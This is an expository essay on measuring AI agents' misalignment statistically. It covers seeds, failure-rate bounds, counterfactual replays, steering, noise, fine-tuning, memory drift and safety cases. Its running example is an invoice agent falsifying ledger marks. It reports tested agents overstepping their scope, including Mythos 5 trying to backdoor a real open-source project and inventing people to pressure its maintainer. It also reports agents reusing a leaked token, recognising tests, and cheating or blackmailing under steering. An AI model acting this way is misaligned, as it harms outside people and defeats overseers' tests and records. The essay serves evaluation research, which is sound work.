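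Tests that the agent can't recognise weaken the signal instead. Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on how far behaviour can then differ. Let I be the information, in natural units, that the agent's input carries about whether it is in a test or in real use, with each equally likely beforehand. The largest difference V in the probability of any behaviour between the two satisfies

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

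If I is 0.02, an agent that never makes a false mark in tests can make one in at most 20% of real runs. If I is zero, the rate of false marks must be the same in tests and real runs.

How well an observer can tell real transcripts from simulated ones sets a similar limit. If the best possible observer, shown one of each, picks out the simulated one with probability q, the rates can differ by at most 2q − 1. If the 62% from the UK institute's everyday tasks were the best anyone could do, the limit would be 24 percentage points. That is still a lot for an agent that handles thousands of invoices. An agent may also be better at recognising tests than its answers to a direct question suggest. For the sabotage scenarios, the limit can't be calculated even this way, because the institute has no real transcripts of the same tasks.

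Even a hidden test can include only a finite number of cases. The invoice agent might be unable to tell a test batch from a real one and still falsify the ledger whenever a particular supplier's name appears. If that supplier isn't in any of the test batches, the agent will pass them all.

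## Changing the random seed

Even if every new batch resembles the tested one, the invoice agent may process a batch correctly today and mishandle the same batch tomorrow. Its 2 bad runs in 100 differed from the other 98 only in the sampling seed. Two other seeds also affect what a tester sees. If a program generates her test batches, the environment's seed determines the suppliers' names, the amounts and which documents are missing. The training run that produced the agent also had a seed.

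| Seed | What a new one changes | What repeated draws show |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling seed | The draws that pick the agent's outputs | How often this agent misbehaves in one condition |
| Environment's seed | The details of the simulated task | How often this agent misbehaves across instances of one scenario |
| Training seed | The starting weights and the order of the training data | How often a training method produces an agent that misbehaves |

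### How often one agent fails

Let p be the probability that a run with a fresh sampling seed contains misaligned behaviour, with everything else fixed. One run goes well with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, N of them all go well with probability (1 − p)^N, so

$$\Pr(\text{at least one failure in } N \text{ runs}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If the invoice agent's true rate of false marks is 2% per run, a test of 100 runs has an 87% chance of including at least one false mark and a 13% chance of including none.

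The tester doesn't know p, so she has to reason in the other direction. Suppose she sees no failures in n runs. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a record this clean would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 100 clean runs the bound is 3%, and with 1,000 it is 0.3%. (This doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of being below the bound, which would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand.)

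The invoice agent failed twice, which raises the bound to 6.2%. An agent with a true rate of 5% would make two or fewer false marks in 12% of such tests. So the 100 runs don't establish that the rate is below 5%, let alone at most 2%.

Suppose many companies buy the agent and together run it a million times a year. A result of 100 clean test runs would be compatible with 30,000 bad runs a year. If the true rate were one in a million, the chance of at least one bad run in the year would be 63%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the rate would have to be about one in 20 million, and the tester would need about 58 million clean runs to support a claim that the rate is that low with 95% confidence.

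### "Never" and "rarely"

No number of clean runs can prove that an agent never makes a false mark, though a single failure would disprove it. Repeating the test with random seeds is a slow way to find one. If the agent fails in one run in a million, 1,000 runs have a 0.1% chance of containing a failure. A tester who can read the model's output probabilities does better to look for points in a run where the agent has a small probability of skipping a check, force the agent to skip it, and see what it does next.

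She can't estimate a failure rate from the failures she finds this way, because she picked those runs for being bad. For that, she has to draw the seeds at random, decide in advance how many runs to do, and count every run.

The word "never" also calls for caution when the sampling seed varies. The standard formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every possible fragment of text a probability above zero, so some sequence of draws will produce a false mark unless the software discards unlikely fragments. Taken literally, "never, under any sampling seed" is a test that barely distinguishes between agents, because nearly every agent fails it.

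The company could instead set a maximum rate that suits the number of runs it expects, though it has to choose the rate, as with the threshold in the probabilistic definition of robustness. Or it could install ledger software that rejects a mark until the agent has opened both documents. That could justify saying "never" about marks made without opening them, but the claim would be about the agent and the software together. The model might be just as willing to skip the check.

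### A hundred runs on one batch, or one run on each of a hundred

The 3/n rule covers only what the tester drew at random. If she repeats one batch 100 times, the bound applies to that batch.

Suppose the agent that falsifies the ledger whenever one particular supplier appears never does so otherwise. If that supplier is in 1 batch in 50, the agent's overall failure rate is 2%. A tester who picks one batch at random and runs it 100 times has a 98% chance of seeing no failures and a 2% chance of seeing 100. If she runs 100 different batches once each, she has an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure.

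More generally, let p_b be the agent's failure rate on batch b. If she draws m batches at random and runs each one k times, the variance of her estimate of the overall rate is

$$\frac{1}{m}\left[\operatorname{Var}(p_b) + \frac{\operatorname{E}\big(p_b(1-p_b)\big)}{k}\right]$$

For the agent that reacts to one supplier, the estimate's standard deviation is 14 percentage points with one batch and 1.4 with a hundred. For an agent that fails on 2% of runs regardless of the batch, it is 1.4 points in both cases. Spreading a fixed number of runs over more batches therefore never makes the estimate worse.

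Rerunning a batch becomes useful once the agent has failed on it. If the agent fails again under 20 new sampling seeds, something in the batch is probably responsible. If it succeeds under all 20, the first failure may have been due to chance.

### What 122 runs add up to

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge in which an agent attacks a simulated network, for instance to find protected data. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the code.

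AISI ran the challenge 122 times, with seven models and two simulated networks, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine runs.

| Runs counted | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
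|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% |
| The other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |

The pooled rate of 8.2% depends on how many runs AISI gave each model and is not the rate of any single agent. If each model had kept its own failure rate but the runs had been split equally, the pooled rate would have been 3.4%. Pooling also understates the uncertainty about each of the five models that had no failures. Together their 44 runs give an upper bound of about 7%, but a model with only 9 of those runs could have a true rate of 28% and still show no failures in 5% of such tests.

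The figure for Mythos 5 is an average over runs with different conditions. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without exceeding its scope. AISI thinks agents are more likely to overstep when a task seems nearly impossible, but adds that in some runs the agent did so even though it had the instructions it needed.

The 19 actions are an even worse basis for a rate, since most came from one long sequence by one agent. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) calls 17 against 2 "a count, not a rate" and notes that AISI hadn't shown that the two models were tested under matching conditions.

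The runs weren't independent either. One Mythos 5 agent published an access token for an account on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Agents in three other runs found and used the token, including the GPT-5.6 Sol run. That model's 1 in 35 is therefore poor evidence of how it would have behaved without the token. To measure the effect of the sampling seed alone, a tester has to restore the whole environment between runs and remove anything agents have left online. But agents in real use may also find things other agents have left behind, and a test that always removes them can't show how agents would respond.

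AISI's later investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), reports separate results for eight models, each run through 100 fully simulated scenarios. (The paper's "seeds" are scenario descriptions, not random numbers.) Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 in none. The eight rates average 13.5%, which describes none of the models, and the average falls to 2.7% without the two highest.

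Two equal rates can also have different explanations. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's zero attack rate may therefore not hold in scenarios where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5's zero rate may be partly due to it suspecting an alignment test, since the newer Anthropic models did so more often.

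### Starting again from the middle of a run

A tester can also keep the first part of a run and draw new random numbers only for the rest. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic did this with the transcript of the GitHub attack. From one point in it, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

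This is compatible with the 9 bad runs in 43, because the 83% is the probability of an attack once the agent has reached that point, and most runs may never reach it. Replays can show whether a bad action was a fluke of the last few random draws, and here it wasn't. They are a less natural test of the other models, which had to continue from a history that Mythos 5 wrote and that they might rarely produce themselves.

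Järviniemi and Souly's team also restarted the run after changing what the agent had been told. Agents on long tasks often work from a summary of their earlier steps because the full record is too long. The team made 16 edits to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 still attacked in every run they observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 31%.

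That comparison shows that the instruction made attacks much rarer, but not whether a particular run that ended in an attack would have gone differently with the instruction.

### Keeping the same seed when the prompt changes

Suppose the invoice agent makes a false mark in 2% of runs under one prompt and 10% under another. The company can't tell from these rates whether a particular run that failed under the first prompt would also have failed under the second.

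In this example, each run's luck is a whole number from 0 to 99, with every number equally likely. The table gives three ways luck could lead to a false mark.

| Link between the runs | Fails under prompt 1 | Fails under prompt 2 | Chance of failing under 2, given a failure under 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number, overlapping failures | 0 and 1 | 0 to 9 | 100% |
| New number for prompt 2 | 0 and 1 | 0 to 9 | 10% |
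| Same number, separate failures | 0 and 1 | 90 to 99 | 0% |

In every row, the agent fails 2% of the time under prompt 1 and 10% under prompt 2. Running each prompt a million more times with new seeds would measure those rates very precisely but give no evidence for one row over another. Choosing a row requires an assumption about what it means for a run to have the same luck under another prompt.

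Someone who only wants to know which prompt is safer can draw new seeds, but reusing seeds may make the comparison more precise. With 100 runs of each prompt, the standard error of the difference is 3.3 percentage points if the draws are separate and 2.7 if the failures overlap. Reusing a seed doesn't guarantee an overlap, though. Once the agent's text differs between the two runs, the 500th random number might pick a word in a supplier's name in one run and determine whether the agent opens the delivery record in the other. In a long run, reusing a seed is probably much like drawing a new one.

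### When the same token means something else

One way to link two runs more carefully is to fix the random numbers attached to each token, the fragment of text that a model picks at every step. The model gives each token v a score λ_v, and the sampler adds a random number U_v, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$\text{next token} = \arg\max_v\,(\lambda_v + U_v)$$

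This gives each token exactly the probability that the model assigned to it. To work out what would have happened under another prompt, one recalculates the scores and keeps every U_v the same. If nobody recorded the random numbers, one can infer which values would have led to the observed token, but many values would have, so the answer is again a probability.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) argues that this suits agents badly, because inferring the random numbers from an observed token always makes that token more likely under the new prompt, whatever it means there. In the paper's example, an agent in a game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Keeping the same random number for each token makes the agent more likely to face the lion because it hid from the bear.

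For the invoice agent, the answer can depend on how the options are numbered, even when the agent's motives stay the same. Suppose the agent chooses between "1" and "2" at a single invoice, and fails 2% of the time under the first prompt and 10% under the second. If "1" means skipping the check under both prompts, the random numbers that lead to a failure under the first prompt also lead to one under the second, so the answer is 100%. If the second prompt lists the options in the opposite order, so that "2" means skipping the check, the same method gives 0%.

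Pona and colleagues link the meaning of the actions instead. They choose a property that matters, such as whether an action is cautious, and infer the random numbers behind it. They then work out the property's likely value in the new situation and pick an action that fits. In the game, an agent that hid from the bear becomes more likely to avoid the lion. The method needs only samples of the model's output.

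They tested it on short texts. In one experiment, they altered GPT-2-XL's internal representations so that biographies of men became more like biographies of women, and checked whether the person's profession stayed the same. In another, they changed the last token of a prompt and checked whether the emotion of the resulting comment stayed the same. The figures show how often the most probable profession or emotion changed.

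| Experiment | Token-level link | Link by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Profession, GPT-2-XL | 40% | 4% |
| Emotion, GPT-2-XL | 32% | 2% |
| Emotion, Llama-3.2-1B | 37% | 5% |

The models are small and write short passages. The method's advantage is also partly built in, because the method aims to preserve the feature that the table measures. For the games, the paper gives only illustrative cases. Someone also has to choose the description. If the company calls a false mark "careless", it links the run to other careless actions, while calling it "dishonest" might link the run to different ones.

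Pona and colleagues prove that averaging their method's answers over all possible random numbers gives the ordinary probabilities under the new prompt. This is reassuring about the method, but it also means that observed rates can't show whether "careless" or "dishonest" was the right description. An investigator who says that a particular bad run would have gone well under another prompt should therefore explain how she linked the two runs.

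### Different training runs

The company bought one agent, but the developer could have trained another with the same data and settings and a different seed. Suppose a training method produces agents that average a 2% rate of false marks. Every agent might fail 2% of the time, or 19 agents in 20 might never fail while the other fails 40% of the time. The difference matters a great deal to a company that buys the one that fails, and 100 runs of one of the other 19 would not show that the method can produce such an agent.

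Researchers knew by 2020 that training seeds could matter this much. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned (trained further) 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on an ordinary test, but their scores ranged from 0% to 66.2% on cases such as recognising that "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor".

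*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) reports the same problem in other fields, including medical imaging. Models that did equally well on held-out data could behave differently under changed conditions, even when they differed only in their training seed. The training method did not determine which of these models the developer would get.

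More recent work on misalignment has less dramatic results, though it doesn't isolate the training seed. Much of it concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, also gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the step size changed during training. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had learnt the bad advice at least as well as the other but was clearly better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong cases.

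The largest gap of this kind also shrank as they collected more answers from each model. Part of an apparent difference between training runs can therefore be noise from the sampling seed. If two agents both have a true failure rate of 2%, 100 runs of each could easily show 1 failure for one and 4 for the other. But this experiment covered only one model and one set of bad examples, and changing the schedule isn't the same as changing the seed.

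In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time. Each model gave 1,344 answers, so the rates are fairly precise for these three models. They don't show that bad financial advice causes more misalignment than bad medical or sports advice, because a second model trained on the same financial data might have scored 27%.

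Repeating the training with different seeds would help. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) does this three times for most of its experiments and reports the mean. But three agents with rates of 20% have the same mean as two with 0% and one with 60%, so detecting an occasional bad agent requires the separate results. Three agents are also a very small sample of what a training method can produce. Even if all three turned out well, the exact 95% upper confidence bound on the method's chance of producing a bad one would be 63%.

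Training many agents and keeping the best can also make the chosen agent look safer than it is. Suppose a developer trains 20 agents that all have a true failure rate of 2%, tests each 100 times, and releases one with no failures. Each agent has a 13% chance of passing every test, so there is a 94% chance that at least one will, though it would be no better than the others. To estimate the chosen agent's failure rate, the developer has to test it again with new sampling seeds and leave out the results that led to its selection.

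## Changing the agent's internal state

An agent's internal state can change without the agent being retrained from scratch. For example, the invoice agent might write notes to itself, someone might rewrite its prompt, or the company might train it a little more on last year's invoices. Before judging the effect of such a change, a tester has to decide whether it changed the agent or only its environment.

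### Where the agent ends

The sentence "Invoices from Hartmann never need checking", about one of the company's suppliers, could reach the model by several routes.

| Where the sentence appears | If the agent is the model alone | If the agent includes prompt, tools and memory |
|---|---|---|
| An email from Hartmann | Environment | Environment |
| The system prompt | Environment | Agent |
| A note in memory | Environment | Agent |
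| Training data | Agent | Agent |

Suppose that the agent makes a false mark in 40 runs out of 100 when the sentence is in its memory, and in 2 out of 100 when it isn't. If the agent is the model alone, the tester gave one agent two inputs, and it failed to stay below 5 in 100 on one of them. If the agent includes its memory, the tester compared two agents, and the one with the empty memory still meets the limit. The results fit both descriptions equally well. Counting the memory as part of the agent doesn't help the company, because the company still needs to know which of the two agents it will be running next month.

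Whether skipping the check counts as unintended also depends on how the sentence reached the agent. If a manager put it in the system prompt, the agent is following the company's instructions when it skips the check. If Hartmann put it in an email, the agent is letting a supplier set the company's rules. If the agent saved it as a note in memory, the answer depends on whether it was recording a manager's decision or a shortcut it had invented.

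*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* makes a general argument for testing more than the model. It treats an agent's behaviour in use, B, as a function of three things:

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

M is the weights, S is the scaffold (including prompt, memory and tools), and C is the context (the users, their tasks and any oversight). In the paper's example, two medical services use the same model. One passes each question straight to the model, so it answers a question about a drug interaction at once. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it answers. A test of the weights alone gives both services the same score, so it can't show which is safer.

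The paper also reports an experiment with three models, four scaffolds and 180 transcripts. Two coders rated how well each system helped the user check its answers, from 0 to 2. A prompt that asked for such help raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, but GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every scaffold. A scaffold that works on one model may therefore do nothing for another. (Each pairing had only about 15 transcripts, and helping users check an answer is a long way from having the right objectives.)

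One objection is that only tests of the model alone are cheap, repeatable and comparable between companies. The paper accepts that comparability matters and proposes testing models in a fixed set of scaffolds. Another objection is that companies already monitor the systems they run. But clicks, retention and completed tasks mostly show whether a system serves the company's goals, and an agent that cleared its list of open invoices by falsifying records would score very well on them. The paper also surveyed 16 benchmarks and found that none measured whether a system helps users check its answers. It concedes that a survey with other categories would have found other gaps, but the example of the two medical services doesn't depend on the survey.

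The weights alone don't determine how an agent will behave, but testing them can still be informative. If a model falsified ledgers in every scaffold tested, the company should expect it to do the same in its own. A result for one exact combination of M, S and C would stop applying as soon as somebody edited the prompt, so it is more useful to hold M fixed and let S vary over a stated range, such as all the notes the agent might write in a month.

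### Brain surgery and ordinary experience

Carlsmith includes or excludes a change according to how it reaches the system. He counts inputs through the intended channels but not direct changes to the system's internals, the equivalent of brain surgery on a soldier, because he wants to know how the system responds to inputs, not how the world might turn it into something else.

The comparison is persuasive because loyalty concerns how the soldier responds to orders, bribes and threats. A surgeon who rewires the soldier's brain bypasses those responses, so if the soldier then deserts, his desertion is not evidence that he would have taken a bribe.

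But soldiers also change in other ways. A soldier might reread his own diary of complaints until he turns against the army, or the army's training course might make him a different man. An enemy agent might even persuade him to volunteer for the operation. Something similar to each can happen to an AI agent.

Agents that write their own memory resemble the soldier with the diary. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that save well-rated runs in memory and look them up when a similar task arrives. They may also write new tools, or adopt them from online repositories, to reuse later. The notes come through a channel that the designers built, so on Carlsmith's rule they are inputs to the model, and misaligned behaviour that follows from them counts. But if the tester includes memory in the agent, the same notes change its internal state without any attacker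 or engineer interfering.

Continued training changes the weights directly, but the designers intend it, and some of the data may come from the agent's own work. Suppose the agent can produce quick, highly rated batches by skipping checks, and the company trains it on highly rated batches. What the agent does this month then helps to set its weights for next month. The designers would want the agent to stay aligned through this training.

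An input can also lead an agent to modify itself. For example, an email from a supplier might persuade the invoice agent to delete the line in its prompt file that requires checks. The edit changes the agent, but the agent made it in response to an ordinary input. Similarly, Carlsmith says a system isn't fully aligned if some input leads it to improve its own capabilities in misaligned ways, or in ways that result in misaligned behaviour. But if a system builds another that turns out misaligned for reasons other than the builder's objectives, he doesn't count this against the builder's alignment.

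In all these cases, the agent's own responses help to cause the change. A tester could count changes that the agent brings about by responding to ordinary inputs, and exclude those that somebody imposes from outside. This rule keeps what is right about the soldier comparison and also covers memory, self-editing and some continued training. Yet testers often impose changes from outside, hoping to learn about the original agent.

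### Three readings of a bad result

Suppose a tester alters the invoice agent's activations, and the rate of false marks rises from 2% to 20%. She could read this result in three ways:

- Revealed: the agent already had a disposition to skip checks, and the change brought it out.
- Made: the change produced a different agent, whose behaviour says little about the original.
- Distance: the size of the change shows how far the original agent is from misbehaving.

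The distance reading is compatible with either of the other two. It requires testing changes of several sizes, and the result is most informative when compared with another agent's. To choose between the "revealed" and "made" readings, the tester needs a control whose result should differ depending on which is true.

| Method | What changes | What stays fixed | A useful control |
|---|---|---|---|
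| Steering | Activations, in a chosen direction | Weights, prompt, tools, starting memory | A random direction of the same size |
| Noise | Activations, in random directions | Weights, prompt, tools, starting memory | The same noise on tasks that test only ability |
| Further training | Weights | Prompt, tools, starting memory, test tasks | As much training on harmless data |

### Steering

Steering best supports the "revealed" reading when it pushes a model in a direction that already predicts its behaviour. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues looked for such directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had the model write stories about characters with each of 171 emotions, and averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion. They don't claim that the model feels anything. They then had it choose between pairs of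 activities drawn from a set of 64, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" direction, the more the model tended to prefer it (a correlation of 0.71). For "hostile" the correlation was −0.74.

Next, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model while it read half of the activities and used the other half as controls. Steering towards "blissful" raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering towards "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time against some rival would now be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering closely followed the correlation they had found without steering (r = 0.85). If the vectors had only disrupted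 the model, there would be no reason to expect this match.

These are preferences between activities, but the same study found that emotion directions also affect how often the model uses blackmail or cheats on a task. According to The Decoder, steering towards "desperate" made cheating more common and steering towards "calm" made it less common. These results don't show whether a pile of invoices would ever activate the "desperate" direction that strongly.

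*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised the share of harmful requests it carried out from 4% to 42%. At least some of this rise probably came from weaker refusals, because the steering vectors consistently had less effect on harmful answers when the experimenters removed the part that lined up with the model's direction for refusing. This favours the view that steering made the model behave harmfully over the view that it revealed a tendency the model already had.

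In Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, the direction itself came from a badly trained model. The experimenters fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code and calculated v, the average difference between its activations and the original model's on the same prompts. They then added a multiple of v to the original model's activations h:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

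The original model almost never gave coherent harmful answers to the test requests. The fine-tuned model gave more, and the original model steered with α = 3 gave the most. The steering direction came from training on bad code, so this result doesn't reveal a hidden objective in the original model. The steered model received three times the average shift that training caused, so it also isn't equivalent to the fine-tuned model.

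Cao and colleagues also found that harmful answers became more common as α rose, but then declined at higher strengths as the output degenerated. Their measure counts only coherent answers, so a tester who tried only one very high strength might conclude that the model was safe. To measure distance, testers should start at low strengths and increase α until harmful answers first appear.

*Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering a model for a harmless purpose can move its representations of harmful requests towards those typical of harmless ones, which reduces the "safety margin". The steered model might still refuse plainly worded harmful requests but comply more easily with cleverly worded ones.

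### Noise

A tester who adds noise doesn't have to choose a direction, so she can't have chosen one that leads to bad behaviour. Shahani and Scheutz (2025), in *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, added random numbers to the activations A at every layer:

$$A' = A + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The noise values average zero, and σ sets their typical size. Most of the open models tested gave more harmful answers under noise, with increases of up to 27%. Qwen2.5 was an exception, going directly from coherent refusals to incoherent output or no output.

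The result is better evidence of how far noise can disturb the model before it stops refusing than of whether the model had a harmful objective all along. The prompts asked for harmful content, and a model that can still follow instructions but can no longer refuse will supply it, whether or not it has such an objective.

Even for that purpose, the tester needs to know whether the noise damages refusals before it damages everything else. Shahani and Scheutz also gave 15 competition maths problems to a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. It solved 4 without noise, an average of 3.2 to 4.2 with σ between 0.004 and 0.006, and 0.8 with σ at 0.008. Its maths ability survived small amounts of noise, but it complied with 71% of the harmful requests even without noise, so there were few refusals for the noise to remove. A proper control would run both tests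 on one model at the same noise levels.

Shahani and Scheutz used trial runs to choose noise levels at which the score differed significantly from the baseline and the output was still coherent. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it makes a significant effect more likely than choosing the levels in advance would. The levels are also hard to compare across models, because the same σ disturbs a model with smaller activations more. Sofroniew and colleagues avoid this problem in steering by stating steering strength relative to the average size of the activations.

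A model might also notice a change to its internal state and conclude that it is in a test, even though the prompt hasn't changed. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that models can recognize two such changes, and cites a 2025 report by Lindsey that Claude Opus 4.1 can identify the direction in which an experimenter steers it.

### Further training

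Further training changes an agent's weights, so if the agent then behaves badly, the natural first reading is that the training made it misaligned. Shahani and Scheutz report that a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek R1 complied with 71% of harmful requests, compared with 1% for a safety-tuned Llama model. They attribute the difference to the additional training, but the comparison has no control. The distilled model may descend from a version of Llama that never had the safety training, in which case it had no trained refusals to lose.

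A better experiment would train one copy of a model on the suspect data, train a second on the same amount of harmless data, and leave a third alone. The second copy is needed because training on harmless data can weaken safety too. Shahani and Scheutz cite Qi and colleagues (2024), who found a 15–30% loss of safety after fine-tuning on benign tasks. Qi and colleagues also found that as few as ten harmful examples can seriously weaken a model's safety, which suggests that distance could be measured in training examples.

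To separate "revealed" from "made", the tester could also give the same training to a reference model that is known to make its checks for the right reasons. If the invoice agent starts skipping checks after 10 bad examples and the reference model after 1,000, the training probably brought out something that was already in the agent. If both need about 1,000, "made" is more plausible. The invoice agent might simply learn everything faster, so the tester should also compare how quickly the two models pick up a harmless habit, such as a new date format. The main difficulty is finding a reference model whose objectives are known.

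### States the model would not otherwise enter

Steering can also change behaviour through a mechanism that the agent does not use in its ordinary work. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that common ways of editing activations often put a model into states outside its normal range.

Combining parts of different natural states can produce a state that is not natural. Suppose each natural state is a pair of numbers that lies within a circle of radius r around the origin. Taking the first number from the natural state (r, 0) and the second from the natural state (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the circle because it is r√2 from the origin.

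Moving an internal value outside its natural range can be harmless if one only cares about behaviour. The change may have no effect on later layers, or those layers may depend only on the value's sign, so that raising it from 3 to 5 makes no difference even if 5 never occurs naturally in that setting.

In the cases Grant and colleagues call pernicious, the unnatural state activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is normally inactive in that context. They give the example of a three-unit network that outputs A if its units sum to more than zero. To turn B states into A states, they add the difference between the average A state and the average B state, a common way to build a steering vector.

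| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, case 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A, case 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Steered B, case 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Steered B, case 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

Steering produces the answer A in both cases, but in case 1 it does so only through unit 3, which no natural state activates. If A stood for skipping a check, a tester who looked only at the answers might wrongly think she had found the mechanism behind the agent's ordinary lapses.

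As a control, Grant and colleagues move the steered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. This sets unit 3 to zero and the answer is no longer A, so they conclude that the effect depended on the unnatural state. But the control also cancels the change in case 2, which used only an ordinary unit. In both cases, the nearest mixture is halfway between the two natural A states, where all three units are zero. A mixture of natural states need not be a natural state, so this control can remove genuine effects as well as artificial ones.

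An intervention can also have a dormant effect, which appears only in another context. In a second version of the network, the answer also depends on a context value from elsewhere. After steering, the network answers A when this value is below 0.75 and a third answer, C, when it is above 0.75. Without steering, no value below 1 would produce C. A tester who tried only values below 0.75 would miss this effect, and no tester can try every context.

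Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably tell harmful divergences from harmless ones. They recommend reporting how far an intervention moves the model from its natural states and repeating the intervention in different contexts. Whether an unnatural state matters also depends on the claim being tested. For practical alignment, the tester can ignore the state if none of the agent's actual inputs will produce it. For full alignment, the tester would have to show that no physically possible input could produce it.

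### Many small changes

Most agents in use change gradually. Suppose the company updates the invoice agent every month and accepts each update if the rate of false marks is no more than 1 percentage point above the previous month's. After 20 accepted updates, the rate could have risen from 2% to 22%. No single check would show the full increase, because the company compares each update only with the previous month's agent.

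Comparing every version with the original, or with a fixed ceiling, solves this problem and makes drift easier to detect. With 100 runs of each version, the difference between 2% and 3% has a standard error of 2.2 points, so one month's rise can't be distinguished from noise. If the rate has reached 12% after ten months, the difference from the original is nearly three standard errors.

Drift can be sudden. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested agents before and after they accumulated memories of their own experience, and found that these memories could weaken their safety. In one service scenario, safety remained stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60, so a test at round 50 would have given no warning. By contrast, the paper found cumulative decay when the models themselves evolved. It suggests that specific incidents can trigger the collapse in an agent with memory. One collapse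 is little evidence of how often this happens, but it is a reason to test after unusual events as well as on a schedule.

To find out whether memory is responsible for a change in alignment, the tester can run two copies of the agent with the same weights, freezing the memory of one and letting the other keep updating. *MemEvoBench* (2026) makes this comparison and tracks how small biases grow into systematic errors over repeated updates. The experimenters put misleading content into the memory alongside correct information, so their results are better evidence of how agents handle misleading notes than of how often agents write them.

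### Assuming that nobody modifies the agent

Developers may rely on test results long after the tests. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, examine how a developer could argue that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They call such a structured argument a safety case, and divide the risk into three factors:

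$$P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{unacceptable outcome} \mid \text{will scheme})$$

Evidence of alignment bears on the middle factor. A developer might test the system with staged opportunities to misbehave, or argue that its training was unlikely to produce a schemer. Both approaches assume that nobody will later modify the system, for instance by fine-tuning, in a way that makes it more likely to scheme. They also assume that the weights are safe from theft and tampering. Balesni and colleagues think arguments from alignment can support a safety case but are too undeveloped to be its main basis.

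The assumption can matter more than the test result. Suppose that tests support a probability of 1% for the middle factor, that there is a 20% chance somebody modifies the agent, and that a modified agent has a 30% chance of scheming. The overall probability is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%. Almost nine tenths of that comes from modified agents, which the developer never tested. If the tests supported a probability of 0.1% instead of 1%, the total would fall only to about 6.1%.

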